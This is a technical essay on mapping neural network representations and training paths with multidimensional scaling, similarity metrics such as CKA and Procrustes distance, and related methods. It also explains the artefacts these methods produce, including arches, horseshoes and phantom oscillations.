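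Lampinen and colleagues found the direction by fitting a classifier to basic science questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The true answer was "yes" for half the questions, so the classifier couldn't succeed by telling the two words apart. They fitted a first version without any preceding conversation. When a conversation began by announcing that it was opposite day and giving a few reversed answers, the true and false answers switched sides along this direction. It apparently reflected which answer the model was supposed to give. They therefore included opposite-day examples in the training set and looked for a direction that still separated true from false.

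For a set of questions Q, they measured the separation with a margin. If w is the direction, and h⁺ and h⁻ are the states at the true and false answers, the margin is

$$M=\sum_{q\in Q} w\cdot(h_q^+-h_q^-).$$

It is positive when the true answers lie further along the direction and negative when the false ones do. Any movement both answers share cancels out, which removes much of the effect of position and general topic.

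They then replayed two conversations that other models had taken part in or written, as if Gemma had said the other models' lines. In one, a model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, a model talked about chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The margin for the science questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but it became negative for questions about the subject of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" The science questions are a good control because they came at the same points in the same conversations, so position and length alone can't explain the reversal.

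Gemma's accuracy on the same sets of questions changed as well:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness talk | After chakras talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

People can dispute the right answers to questions about consciousness, so Lampinen and colleagues added the conversation about chakras. It gave the clearest result in the table, but the set of questions may have been small, since 77.8 per cent is seven out of nine.

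The margin changed in a similar way when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, so replaying another model's words wasn't responsible. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. It hardly moved after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed only modestly after a story about a conscious model. Subject matter alone therefore affects the margin less than apparently having taken part in the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's states adapt to the role it is playing, and the swings in the argument fit that explanation better than a lasting change in what the model knows.

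The effect appeared about a third of the way through the layers and persisted in later ones. It was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion one. The study covers few conversations, and asking a question may shift the state. It also does not show that Gemma uses this direction when it answers. In a separate experiment, pushing the state along a direction before the answer sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

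A distance map could easily have missed the reversal. If the direction contributes little to the distances between states, it would be missing from the first three dimensions, just as the evidence about depth was in Elman's network. Separate maps for each turn could also hide the reversal if they contained only the questions about chakras, because Procrustes alignment might undo it. Including the science questions would help, because they stay in place and limit how far the alignment can rotate the map.

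*The Assistant Axis* (2026) follows longer conversations by averaging each response's activations and projecting the average onto the first principal component of the activations for different roles. In Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the projection often drifted away from the models' usual assistant role during conversations about therapy and philosophy, but stayed fairly stable during coding. If position in the conversation alone caused the drift, the projection would have drifted during coding too. Averaging reduces the influence of any single word, but therapy and coding still use different vocabularies, and the words may change as a therapy conversation becomes more personal. Asking the same neutral question after every turn, as Lampinen and colleagues did, would help separate changes in the model's role from changes in its vocabulary.

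## Comparing a network with itself across training

Training changes a network's weights, so a unit that responds to dark pictures in an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) may respond to cats in a later one. The same activation of 0.8 would then mean something different in each checkpoint. Units in separate runs don't correspond, because each run starts from its own random weights.

To compare checkpoints, a researcher runs each one on the same fixed set of inputs, called a probe set. This produces a table of responses for each checkpoint, with one row per input and one column per unit. Each point on the map now stands for a whole table.

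An invented network with two hidden units and a probe set of four pictures shows what can go wrong. Each pair of numbers gives the activations of units 1 and 2.

| Picture | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Checkpoint C | Checkpoint D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black cat | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| White cat | −1, 0 | −1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Black van | 1, 0 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| White van | −1, 0 | −1, −1 | 0, −1 | −1, −1 |

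Checkpoint A separates black from white, C separates cats from vans, and B makes both distinctions. D makes the same distinctions as B, but with the roles of the two units swapped.

### Stacking the responses

The simplest solution is to join the rows of each checkpoint's table into one long vector and apply multidimensional scaling to the Euclidean distances between these vectors. With m inputs and n units, each vector has m × n entries. The squared distance between two checkpoints is the squared distance between their responses to an input, summed over all inputs.

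By this measure, A and B are 2 apart, and A and C are 2.83 apart. B and D are 4 apart, the largest distance, even though both separate the same pictures. If the weights to the next layer had swapped as well, B and D would give identical outputs.

Units are unlikely to swap roles suddenly between successive checkpoints of one run, because each update changes the weights only slightly. Stacking the checkpoints' activation patterns is therefore reasonable over short stretches of training. Over long stretches, it mixes changes in what the layer can distinguish with changes in which units make those distinctions, and between separate runs it is close to meaningless.

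Stacking the weights themselves has the same weakness. In *Projection Path Explorer*, Hinterreiter, Steinparz and colleagues (2020) avoided it by starting all their networks from the same random weights and varying only the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. They made one t-SNE map from 2,500 weights per network and another from confusion matrices, which count how many images of each class the network assigned to every class. On both maps, networks with lower learning rates moved in smaller steps. But a confusion matrix doesn't record which images were misclassified, so two networks that mistake different cats for dogs can have the same matrix.

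### Measures that ignore rotation

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, compare response tables after aligning them as closely as possible. If X and Y are two tables with centred columns, their Procrustes distance is

$$d_P(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|X-YQ\|.$$

This is the same alignment that rotated separate maps to match, but here it acts on the full response tables, before any scaling. Allowing Q only to reorder the units gives a stricter measure, which still treats B and D as the same but counts any other rotation as a change. On the same centred tables, the stacked distance is at least as large as the reordering distance, which is at least as large as the Procrustes distance. A researcher who calculates all three can therefore see how much of an apparent change comes from units exchanging response patterns.

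The Procrustes distance above keeps the overall size of the responses, so it rises if every activation doubles. To ignore size as well, the researcher first scales each table to length 1 and then measures an angle. *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, a 2026 paper that uses this shape distance, gives it in closed form:

$$\rho(X,Y)=\arccos\Big(\sum_k\sigma_k\Big),$$

where the σₖ are the singular values of YᵀX.

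Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Zhang and colleagues used to compare states from two vocabularies, needs no alignment step. It takes the double-centred table of inner products for each checkpoint, G_X and G_Y, and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle G_X,G_Y\rangle}{\|G_X\|\,\|G_Y\|}.$$

Here ⟨G_X, G_Y⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Rotating the units doesn't change either table, so it doesn't change CKA. Taking the arccosine turns the similarity into a distance, Angular CKA. For the four invented checkpoints, the measures give:

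| Pair | Stacked | Procrustes | 1 − CKA | Angular CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 0.29 | 45° |
| B and C | 2 | 2 | 0.29 | 45° |
| A and C | 2.83 | 2.83 | 1 | 90° |
| B and D | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0° |

### Which measures are true metrics

A metric must satisfy three conditions. The distance is zero only between equivalent tables, it is the same in both directions, and the direct distance from A to C is never longer than the route through B (the triangle inequality). Procrustes distance and Angular CKA satisfy all three. Williams and colleagues note that the usual measures based on CKA, on correlated distance matrices and on canonical correlation (which finds matching directions in two tables) can violate the triangle inequality. Measures based on predicting one table from the other by regression aren't even symmetric.

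In the example, 1 − CKA is 0.29 from A to B and from B to C, but 1 from A to C. These values equal the cosine distances between patterns at 0°, 45° and 90°, and no map can show them exactly. Angular CKA puts the checkpoints on a straight line with B in the middle, which is a sensible picture of a layer that gains one distinction and then loses another.

Distances that satisfy the triangle inequality can't always be mapped exactly. The earlier example, a triangle with a fourth point 1 away from every corner, satisfies it but still has a negative eigenvalue. However, Williams and colleagues found that Euclidean spaces could reproduce their distances with little distortion for the collections of networks they studied. Another option is the square root of 2 − 2 × CKA, which is the Euclidean distance between the two normalised tables. Classical scaling can therefore always reproduce it exactly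 if it keeps enough dimensions.

Distances also depend on the size of the probe set. Williams and colleagues found that one rotation-invariant distance was still rising with probe-set size when they used all 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Distances from probe sets of different sizes therefore shouldn't go into the same matrix.

### Networks as paths

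*Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (Lange, Kwok and colleagues, 2022) applied multidimensional scaling to Angular CKA distances to draw a path through the layers of one network, rather than through checkpoints. The network was a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, trained on CIFAR-10. Each point represented one block's responses to 1,000 test images. The Angular CKA distances were scaled to 15 dimensions, and PCA was used to choose two for the picture, which also included points for the raw pixels and the correct labels. The same calculation would work for one layer at successive checkpoints.

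A probe set of 1,000 images was judged sufficient based on how much the results varied across several samples of that size. This check can't show whether a distance would keep rising with a larger probe set.

Lange and colleagues also followed the path through the layers as the network learned, recording it every ten batches of images during the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and once more at epoch 20. Before training, later layers lay further from the pixels but no closer to the labels. Within a few recorded steps, the path began to approach the labels. Its turns, at first slightly wider than 90°, moved closer to 90°, although the researchers had expected training to straighten the path. The trained network's path was roundabout by every measure they tried. They suggest that the measures may not reflect how hard it is to compute one layer's responses from another's, or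 that the network's design may rule out a direct route.

If a layer's responses rotate during training and the next layer's weights don't compensate, the network's output changes, but the two checkpoints still count as identical under Procrustes distance and CKA because both measures ignore rotation. A short distance therefore means that the layer arranges the probe inputs in the same way at both checkpoints, but the network may still give different answers.

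### Comparing the answers

In networks that classify the same set of classes, each output unit represents the same class, such as "cat", in every network. Researchers can therefore compare outputs across checkpoints, training runs and architectures without aligning the units first.

In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues stacked outputs in this way for 100 networks that learned to read handwritten digits. Half of the networks were first pre-trained on the images without labels. On a t-SNE map, the runs within each half moved together for about seven epochs and then separated for good, which the researchers took as a sign that each run was settling into a different solution. But late checkpoints of a single run lie very close together because the network has almost stopped changing. Because t-SNE preserves neighbours, it tends to draw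 these checkpoints as a separate strand, even when the runs are not far apart. Erhan and colleagues also used Isomap, which measures distances along chains of neighbouring points before scaling them. On that map, the pre-trained networks occupied a separate and much smaller region than the others.

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, compared outputs on a far larger scale. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations, which varied the design, size, training algorithm, learning rate, batch size and random starting weights, among other settings. They recorded each network at about 70 points in training, for a total of 151,407 checkpoints. The probe set was the 50,000 training images, so the data for each checkpoint were ten probabilities for each image.

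They measured the difference between two checkpoints P and R with the Bhattacharyya distance,

$$d_B(P,R)=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sum_{c}\sqrt{p_n(c)\,r_n(c)},$$

where pₙ(c) and rₙ(c) are the probabilities that the two checkpoints give to class c for image n. It is zero if they always agree, and it grows as their probabilities overlap less. It isn't a metric. A network that is certain of "cat" and one that is certain of "dog" are infinitely far apart, but each is only 0.35 from a network that gives both classes a probability of one half.

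Mao and colleagues preferred it to the Hellinger distance because that distance multiplies the overlaps for all the images instead of averaging their logarithms. If two networks overlap by 0.99 on every image, the product over 50,000 images is about 10⁻²¹⁸, which is effectively zero. Almost every pair of networks would then be equally far apart, as in the hypothetical layer with eighty single-purpose units, and a map of them would show no useful structure.

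### A map with imaginary directions

The method they used to draw the map, intensive principal component analysis (InPCA), begins like classical scaling. The program puts the Bhattacharyya distances in a table, treats them as if they were already squared, double-centres the table and finds its eigenvectors. Classical scaling would then discard the negative eigenvalues. InPCA keeps them and ranks all the eigenvalues by absolute size. With all the dimensions included, the coordinates reproduce every distance exactly, provided that axes with negative eigenvalues count against the total:

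$$d_B(u,v)=\sum_k \operatorname{sign}(\lambda_k)\,(x_{uk}-x_{vk})^2.$$

Applied to the travel times between Yorkshire railway stations, InPCA would keep the eigenvalue of −964 as its third axis.

However, distances on the map can't be measured with a ruler. Two points that differ by 3 along a positive axis and by 3 along a negative one are at distance zero, although they look 4.2 apart. In the main CIFAR-10 map, whose second axis is negative, some well-trained networks appear more than 4 units from the point for the correct answers, although their Bhattacharyya distance from it is less than 0.2.

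Mao and colleagues marked one point as "truth", where the network assigns a probability of 1 to each image's correct class, and another as "ignorance", where it assigns a probability of one tenth to every class. Networks with ordinary starting weights began near ignorance, and those that trained well ended near truth.

Networks learn at different speeds, so comparing two of them at the same epoch would exaggerate their differences. For each checkpoint, the researchers instead found the nearest point on the shortest path from ignorance to truth, then compared networks that had made equal progress along that path. The networks' design affected their routes most, followed by the training algorithm and batch size. Large residual networks followed much the same route as small ones but moved further with each update. Networks first trained on random labels began far from ignorance but soon joined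 the others. All the routes curved away from the shortest path.

### How much fits in three dimensions

The full space of predictions has 450,000 dimensions, but the first three accounted for 76 per cent of what Mao and colleagues call the "explained stress", and 50 accounted for 98 per cent. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, three dimensions accounted for 84 per cent. For CIFAR-10 test images, which the networks had not trained on, three dimensions accounted for 63 per cent.

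Explained stress is neither Kruskal's stress nor the share of the eigenvalue total. For a map with d dimensions it is

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{k>d}\lambda_k^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}}.$$

The 76 per cent would be 94 per cent without the square root. Ten dimensions accounted for only 56 per cent of the distances in one comparison on test images, using a measure that adds up the errors in the distances themselves.

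Mao and colleagues propose that the number of dimensions is low because different networks learn the same easy images first and the same difficult ones last. Three directions would then describe most of the process: the line from ignorance to truth, the direction in which networks leave ignorance, and the direction from which they approach truth. They tested this by building a map from only four points: ignorance, truth, and the average predictions early and late in training. After they left out checkpoints far from the main group, this map preserved the distances between the rest about as well as the original map did.

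The test supports the description better than the cause, because any family of similar curves between two fixed points would pass it. Part of the similarity comes from the shared endpoints, since ordinary starting weights put almost every network near ignorance and successful training on the probe images takes it close to truth. The test images are more informative because the networks don't have to end at the same place, and on those images the designs followed more distinct routes. The recording schedule may also have some influence, since it sampled early training more often. Even random walks can produce a high share in a few dimensions, so that result needs a baseline.

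Mao and colleagues varied both the inputs and the starting points in experiments with artificial data. For networks that started near ignorance, ten dimensions accounted for 87 per cent of the explained stress, whether a few directions dominated the inputs or all directions varied equally. With ten different starting points, the figure was 85 per cent. They conclude that the structure of real data and the common start both contribute to the low dimensionality. Their artificial results are stronger evidence for the common start, since the dimensionality stayed low even when no directions dominated the inputs.

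### A simpler network with the same shape

In a later paper, *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), largely the same group, looked for the cause in linear models, which are simple enough to solve with equations. Linear networks trained on CIFAR-10 traced a similar shape to deep ones, although the linear networks didn't fit the data perfectly. Axes calculated from the linear networks alone preserved the distances among all the networks nearly as well as axes calculated from all the networks.

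In a linear model, the vector of errors on the training examples after t updates is

$$r_t=(I-\alpha K)^t\,r_0,$$

where α is the learning rate and K is the table of inner products between inputs, divided by their number. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, each update multiplies the error by 1 − αλ. If αλ is 0.5, only a thousandth of the error is left after ten updates. If it is 0.005, 95 per cent is left. When the eigenvalues fall steeply, as they do for many real images, texts and sounds, a network moves a long way in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest.

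In this analysis, the number of dimensions depends on how steeply those eigenvalues fall, how large the target weights are compared with the starting weights, and how many updates the training includes. Smaller starting weights give fewer dimensions because the runs begin closer together, while more updates can give more because slow directions have time to move.

This makes the 2023 finding less mysterious and less specific to deep learning. If a linear model produces nearly the same shape, the shape is weak evidence about what a deep network's layers are doing. But the equations cover only linear regression and some related models, so applying them to deep networks still depends on the resemblance between the maps. An independent group would also need to repeat the comparison on other tasks, especially ones where networks don't all approach the same known answers.

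### Units as points

Two further methods show training in more detail by giving every unit its own point. *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2019) introduced Multislice PHATE (M-PHATE), in which each point is one unit at one epoch. Before multidimensional scaling, the point's coordinates are the unit's responses to a probe set, standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The network's state at each epoch is therefore a cloud of points, so a line can follow one unit through training but not the network as a whole.

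The program links each unit only to similar units in the same epoch and to itself in other epochs. It then runs the linked points through PHATE, which ends with multidimensional scaling.

The main example was a network with three layers of 64 units that learned to read digits over 300 epochs. The points on its map moved in large steps at first and smaller ones later, and units that responded most to the same digit gradually clustered. In another experiment, networks learned several pairs of digits in sequence. Those trained with Adam, a common training algorithm, did worst, and their maps tended to reorganise abruptly at each change of task. Networks that kept training on old examples did best and preserved more of their structure.

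Gigante and colleagues measured what share of each unit's ten nearest neighbours within an epoch were still among its ten nearest on the map. M-PHATE kept 26 per cent and ordinary t-SNE 6 per cent. Choosing neighbours at random from the other 191 units would give about 5 per cent, so M-PHATE did much better than chance but still lost most of the neighbours. Part of its advantage over t-SNE comes from the links, because t-SNE's score rose to 13 per cent when it was given the same linked data.

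### Units, time steps and epochs together

A recurrent network's activations change both within a sequence and across training. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues, 2024) ext
ends the method to show both. Each point in MM-PHATE is one unit at one time step in one epoch. MM-PHATE links a unit to itself at other time steps and epochs, and to similar units at the same time step and epoch. The last stage is again multidimensional scaling.

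They trained an LSTM with 20 units for 200 epochs to recognise the direction of a monkey's reach from recordings of its neurons. In the example they describe, the network reached 74 per cent accuracy on data held back from training. The map showed a clear reorganisation between about epochs 40 and 90, especially at later time steps, while that accuracy rose and levelled off. PCA mainly showed a general drift.

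The table gives the proportion of nearest neighbours that each map kept. LLE (locally linear embedding) describes each point as a mixture of its neighbours.

| Comparison | Neighbours | MM-PHATE | PCA | t-SNE | Isomap | LLE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units at one time step | 5 | 0.621 | 0.417 | 0.440 | 0.290 | 0.293 | 0.291 |
| Units at one time step | 10 | 0.757 | 0.659 | 0.669 | 0.549 | 0.550 | 0.546 |
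| Units at one time step | 15 | 0.852 | 0.835 | 0.834 | 0.802 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| Time steps for one unit | 5 | 0.794 | 0.709 | 0.685 | 0.770 | 0.812 | 0.749 |
| Time steps for one unit | 10 | 0.820 | 0.680 | 0.684 | 0.778 | 0.798 | 0.796 |

With only 19 other units to choose from, random guessing would score about 0.26 for five neighbours, 0.53 for ten and 0.79 for fifteen. The scores for fifteen are therefore not very informative, but MM-PHATE's lead at five is substantial. However, the comparison favours MM-PHATE, because the score tests the two kinds of neighbourhood that MM-PHATE's links describe, and the other methods received the same points without those links.

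Measurements that don't use the map give better evidence of the reorganisation. Xie and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the reach direction from the hidden states at each time step. Between epochs 30 and 50, the classifiers' results on test data began to improve steadily for later time steps, but improved only briefly for earlier ones. They also separately estimated how much information the states contained about the direction, and this was higher for later time steps.

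The researchers also tested MM-PHATE on artificial units driven by a system that first settles to a fixed point and later moves in a cycle. The map showed the change clearly, whereas maps from the standard methods mostly showed the cycle growing larger. In a control, they gave two groups of units the same underlying motion but smoothly distorted one group's coordinates. MM-PHATE placed the groups apart, so units that are separated on its maps don't necessarily follow different dynamics.

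## Curves and clusters that the method produces by itself

Many real recordings form an arch when mapped, as the eight-unit example did. The arch appears because the squared distance between two moments is proportional to the lag between them.

### From lag to arch

Write the squared distance between moments s and t as c|s − t|, where c is the squared length of one step (2 in the example). After double-centring, each entry of B is −½c|s − t| plus terms that depend on s alone or on t alone. The entries of any eigenvector u with a non-zero eigenvalue add up to zero. The terms in s therefore cancel when B multiplies u, and the terms in t add the same constant everywhere:

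$$\lambda u_s=-\frac c2\sum_t |s-t|\,u_t+\text{constant}.$$

As s increases, |s − t| falls steadily until s reaches t and then rises steadily. Its slope changes only at that point, by 2. Comparing the change in slope on both sides of the equation gives

$$\lambda\,(u_{s+1}-2u_s+u_{s-1})=-c\,u_s .$$

The coordinate therefore always bends back towards zero, and it bends more sharply the farther it is from zero. Waves behave like this. The two ends of the recording allow only cosine waves that complete a whole number of half cycles, so coordinate k at moment t is

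$$x_k(t)=\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_k}{T}}\cos\frac{\pi k\,(t-\tfrac12)}{T},\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{c}{2\,(1-\cos(\pi k/T))}.$$

With T = 5 and c = 2, the second formula gives exactly the eigenvalues found earlier, from 5.24 down to 0.55.

The first coordinate completes half a cycle and the second a full one. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, which is the arch. Plotting the third against the second gives a fish-shaped curve that crosses itself, passing through the same point one sixth and five sixths of the way through the recording. A reader who saw only those two axes might report that the network had returned to an earlier state, although the two moments are far apart.

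This derivation doesn't require an orderly process. A random walk, which moves in a random direction at each step, has nearly the same distances as the example, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. We therefore can't tell from a map made from these distances whether a block of activity slid steadily along a row of units or the network's state moved at random.

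The formulas also produce clusters. Every step has the true length √c, but on the two-dimensional map the step from moment t to moment t + 1 has the length

$$\sqrt{\frac{2c}{T}}\;\sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\pi t}{T}+\sin^2\frac{2\pi t}{T}}.$$

In a recording of 100 moments where each state is equally far from the next, the first and last steps along the arch look about one fourteenth as long as the middle one. The points therefore bunch together at both ends, as though the network left one stable state, moved quickly and settled into another. Comparing the distances between consecutive moments in the distance matrix would correct that impression.

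### Three quarters of the variance in two dimensions

Researchers often cite the share of variance in the first few components as evidence that a network's activity is simple. For a random walk, that share is already high. When T is large, λₖ is close to cT²/(π²k²), and the eigenvalues add up to about cT²/6. Dividing one by the other gives the result that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived for component k:

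$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

The first component holds 61 per cent of the variance and the second 15 per cent, for a total of 76 per cent, which the paper rounds to about 80. These shares don't depend on the number of steps or dimensions, as long as there are many steps and far more dimensions than steps. The coordinates follow cos(πkt/n), where n is the number of steps. This is the wave derived above, shifted by half a step. In a simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the shares and curves agreed closely with the formulas.

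A random walk that is pulled towards a fixed centre can also give these curves if the pull is weak. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated such walks, with the pull removing a fraction α of the distance to the centre at every step. Over 1,000 steps, the curves for α = 0.0001 were almost identical to those of a free walk. They began to deform at about 0.001 and were unrecognisable at 0.1. So a network whose activity fluctuates around a constant average can also produce an arch if the recording ends before the network has lost most traces of its starting state.

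They then compared the random walk with the paths that two networks' weights, rather than their activations, took during training. One was a linear model trained on CIFAR-10, and the other was ResNet-50-v2, a deep image classifier with about 25 million weights, trained on ImageNet. The ResNet's shares of variance generally matched those of a random walk, except that the first component held more, especially late in training. The first component would also hold more in a random walk with a steady drift. By the middle of its training, the linear model behaved more like a random walk pulled towards a centre. Over all of training, both paths resembled a random walk whose steps gradually shrink.

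This warning applies only indirectly to maps of checkpoints, because the size of a change in the weights doesn't reliably indicate how much a network's responses to a probe set will change. The resemblance also doesn't mean that training is aimless, since the ResNet learned to classify 71 per cent of its validation images correctly while its weights traced these curves.

In a more recent example, *Invariant-Measure Reasoners*, Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026) plotted the activation states of a network that solves mazes by repeatedly applying the same block of layers to its state. They followed one maze through 512 updates and applied PCA to the 513 states, each a list of 115,200 numbers. The first two components held 77.0 per cent of the variance, one percentage point more than for a long random walk.

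The match doesn't mean the network was following a random walk. Its updates contained no noise in this test, and its path on the map stayed within a limited region and repeatedly traced a loop. A random walk in so many dimensions would almost never return to where it had been. The percentage can't be used to distinguish the two, because quite different kinds of movement give similar values, and a perfect circle would give 100 per cent. Plotting distance against lag would be a much better test, because the distances would fall again at regular lags for a loop but not for a random walk.

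Inui and colleagues were more interested in whether the network's answer changed as it went round the loop. They shaded the map to show which states would give the right answer, and the path crossed repeatedly between the right and wrong regions. The shading is approximate because it sets all the omitted components to their averages, and those components could change the answer. The researchers therefore also calculated the answer from each complete state. These answers alternated between right and wrong too, so the alternation doesn't depend on the map.

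### Horseshoes

A related artefact arises when large distances level off. Suppose five points lie on a straight line, one unit apart, but the measure can't register a distance above 2. It records lags of 1 correctly and gives every longer lag the value 2. Classical scaling then returns these positions:

| Point | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.94 | −0.20 |
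| 3 | 0 | −1.03 |
| 4 | −0.94 | −0.20 |
| 5 | −0.94 | 0.72 |

The line has become a U with upright sides. The two ends should be 4 apart, and only bending the line can bring them within about 2 of each other while keeping neighbours at roughly the right distance.

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods*, found such curves in votes from the 2005 United States House of Representatives. They took the 401 members who had voted in at least 90 per cent of 669 roll calls and calculated the share of votes, d, on which each pair disagreed. They considered d most meaningful for similar members, so they scaled 1 − e⁻ᵈ instead, which is close to d when d is small but rises more slowly as d grows. The three-dimensional map showed two horseshoes, one for each party. The first eigenvalue, 0.132, corresponded to the gap between the parties, and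 the next two, 0.0076 and 0.0063, corresponded to the order of members within each party.

To explain the shape, they analysed a model in which members of a party are equally spaced along a line from 0 to 1. The coordinates were again waves, and the first follows sin(3.67(x − ½)), where x is a member's position on the line. It peaks at x = 0.93 and then falls slightly, so the tips of the horseshoe turn inwards. Ranking members by the first coordinate would therefore place the most extreme ones among more moderate colleagues, but ranking them along the curve avoids this.

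Levelling off is one cause of the bend in this model. Another is that the equations put 1 − e⁻ᵈ into the double-centring step without squaring it, which treats an ordinary distance as a squared one. This bends a line even when the distances don't level off, and it produces the arch in the eight-unit example. Diaconis and colleagues note that unmodified distances give similar waves in their equations, although correctly squared distances would recover the straight line.

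Distances between activation patterns often level off as the lag between them grows. If the eight-unit example had more units and the block kept sliding, the distance would rise to 2.83 at lag 4 and stay there, because the two patterns would no longer share any active units. Cosine distance would level off at 1 for the same reason. Lin proposes treating all pairs beyond an upper threshold as equally different. This deliberately imposes a ceiling, which is enough to explain a horseshoe on a map of those distances.

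The order of points along a horseshoe can still be informative. The members' order mostly agreed with ratings by Americans for Democratic Action, a campaign group that scored them on twenty votes. They disagreed, for example, on two Republicans, Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, who each took the liberal side on 3 of the 20 votes but never on the same one. The group gave them equal scores, while the map placed them at ranks 248 and 373. The program had not been given any measure of how liberal the members were, so recovering most of that order was a finding. With a recording of a network, the researcher already knows the order of the moments, so finding it along a curve shows only that the state changed gradually.

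### Phantom oscillations

If a researcher plots each coordinate against time, the same artefact looks like an oscillation. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Maxwell Shinn showed that PCA can produce oscillating components from data in which nothing oscillates. Dyer and Kording (2023), in a commentary on his paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, describe two sources. One is smoothness, which includes the gradual change discussed so far, and the other is signals that have the same shape but occur at different times.

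The blogger Konstantin (2012) made data of the second kind by generating a vector of 250 numbers, consisting of 50 random levels each repeated five times, and making 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount. Applying PCA to such copies gives sine and cosine waves whatever the original vector, because all shifts are equally likely and so how strongly two positions vary together depends only on how far apart they are. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives a similar link between PCA and waves for physical systems that behave the same way at every position on a grid.

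A hidden layer could easily produce this pattern. Suppose a hundred units each respond to a sentence with one short burst of activity, some early and some late. Each unit's activity rises and falls only once, but the map's higher coordinates rise and fall several times. A researcher who looked only at the coordinates might wrongly conclude that the layer's activity oscillates.

Dyer and Kording add that methods other than PCA have the same problem. Neuroscientists use a variant called jPCA to look for rotation in the activity of many neurons, and it can show rotation where there is none. More flexible methods can also fit accidental details of the data.

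Researchers can use the formula for the coordinates to test for gradual change. Component k of a phantom oscillation has a period of 2T/k, which depends on the length of the recording. If the researcher analyses only the first half, the phantom periods should halve, while a real rhythm of ten steps would still take ten steps. This test would be useful for Lloyd's slowly changing series of brain scans.

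### When a turning point is real

Some researchers who study training argue against dismissing every such curve. They suggest that the first component tracks how far a network has developed, and that the second tends to turn halfway through that development, which may be far from the middle of the training time. The turn could then mark the boundary between two real stages. This is still a conjecture, though it seems to fit some cases.

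A small calculation supports the idea that the second coordinate turns about halfway through the movement rather than halfway through the time, but it doesn't support inferring stages from that turn. Suppose six moments are joined by five steps at right angles to one another, with squared lengths of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The second coordinate then turns at moment 2, when the path has covered 16/31 of its total squared length, or just over half. If all the steps were equal, it would turn midway between moments 3 and 4. The path has no stages, only steps that keep getting shorter. Lowering the learning rate during training could have the same effect.

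In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) had independent evidence for a turn. They trained small transformers to predict numbers from a series of examples. Each series followed a hidden rule, and the researchers varied the number of rules in the training data from one to 32,768, with one further run using unlimited rules. A network can solve this task by memorising its training rules or by using ridge regression, a general method that also works for new rules. With intermediate numbers of rules, the networks first approached the general method and later switched to the memorised rules.

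The researchers gave every checkpoint the same 512 series and joined its predictions into one vector of 8,192 numbers. They applied PCA to the checkpoints from all the runs together. They added points for the two ideal solutions afterwards, so these points did not affect the axes. The paths of networks trained on an intermediate number of rules bent towards the point for ridge regression before turning towards the memorised solution.

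The first two components held only 27.5 per cent of the variance, so the map alone would be weak evidence. Carroll and colleagues warn that time series can produce such curves by themselves. They trust the turn because each network's error on new rules was lowest at about the same point in training and then rose again. They also measured, without the map, how far the networks' predictions were from those of the two ideal solutions, and this confirmed which networks had come close to ridge regression.

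I think this is the right way to use a turning point. A researcher can use it to decide where to look, but then needs a measurement that doesn't depend on the map to show that something changed there. Here, the error on new rules would have revealed the change without the map, but the map made it easier to see how the number of rules affected the route.

### Building a null model

A null model is artificial data that have some properties of the real recording but lack the structure of interest. The researcher scales both datasets in the same way and checks whether the results look different. The null model should keep the gradual change that causes the arch, and shuffling the recording's time points destroys that change.

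Random walks with matched step lengths are a better baseline. The researcher measures the length of every step in the full activation space, generates a walk with steps of the same lengths in random directions, and applies the same analysis to that walk. Repeating this many times shows how much the output of the analysis varies by chance.

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) used such a baseline in *Progressive Cramming*. They searched for a single input vector that would make a language model reproduce the beginning of a text exactly, then repeatedly added the next token and adjusted the vector, up to hundreds or thousands of tokens. The points on each path are these input vectors, not activation patterns, but the geometry is the same. Tarasov and colleagues call the paths low-dimensional because 30 to 100 components covered 99 per cent of the variance in spaces with 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions.

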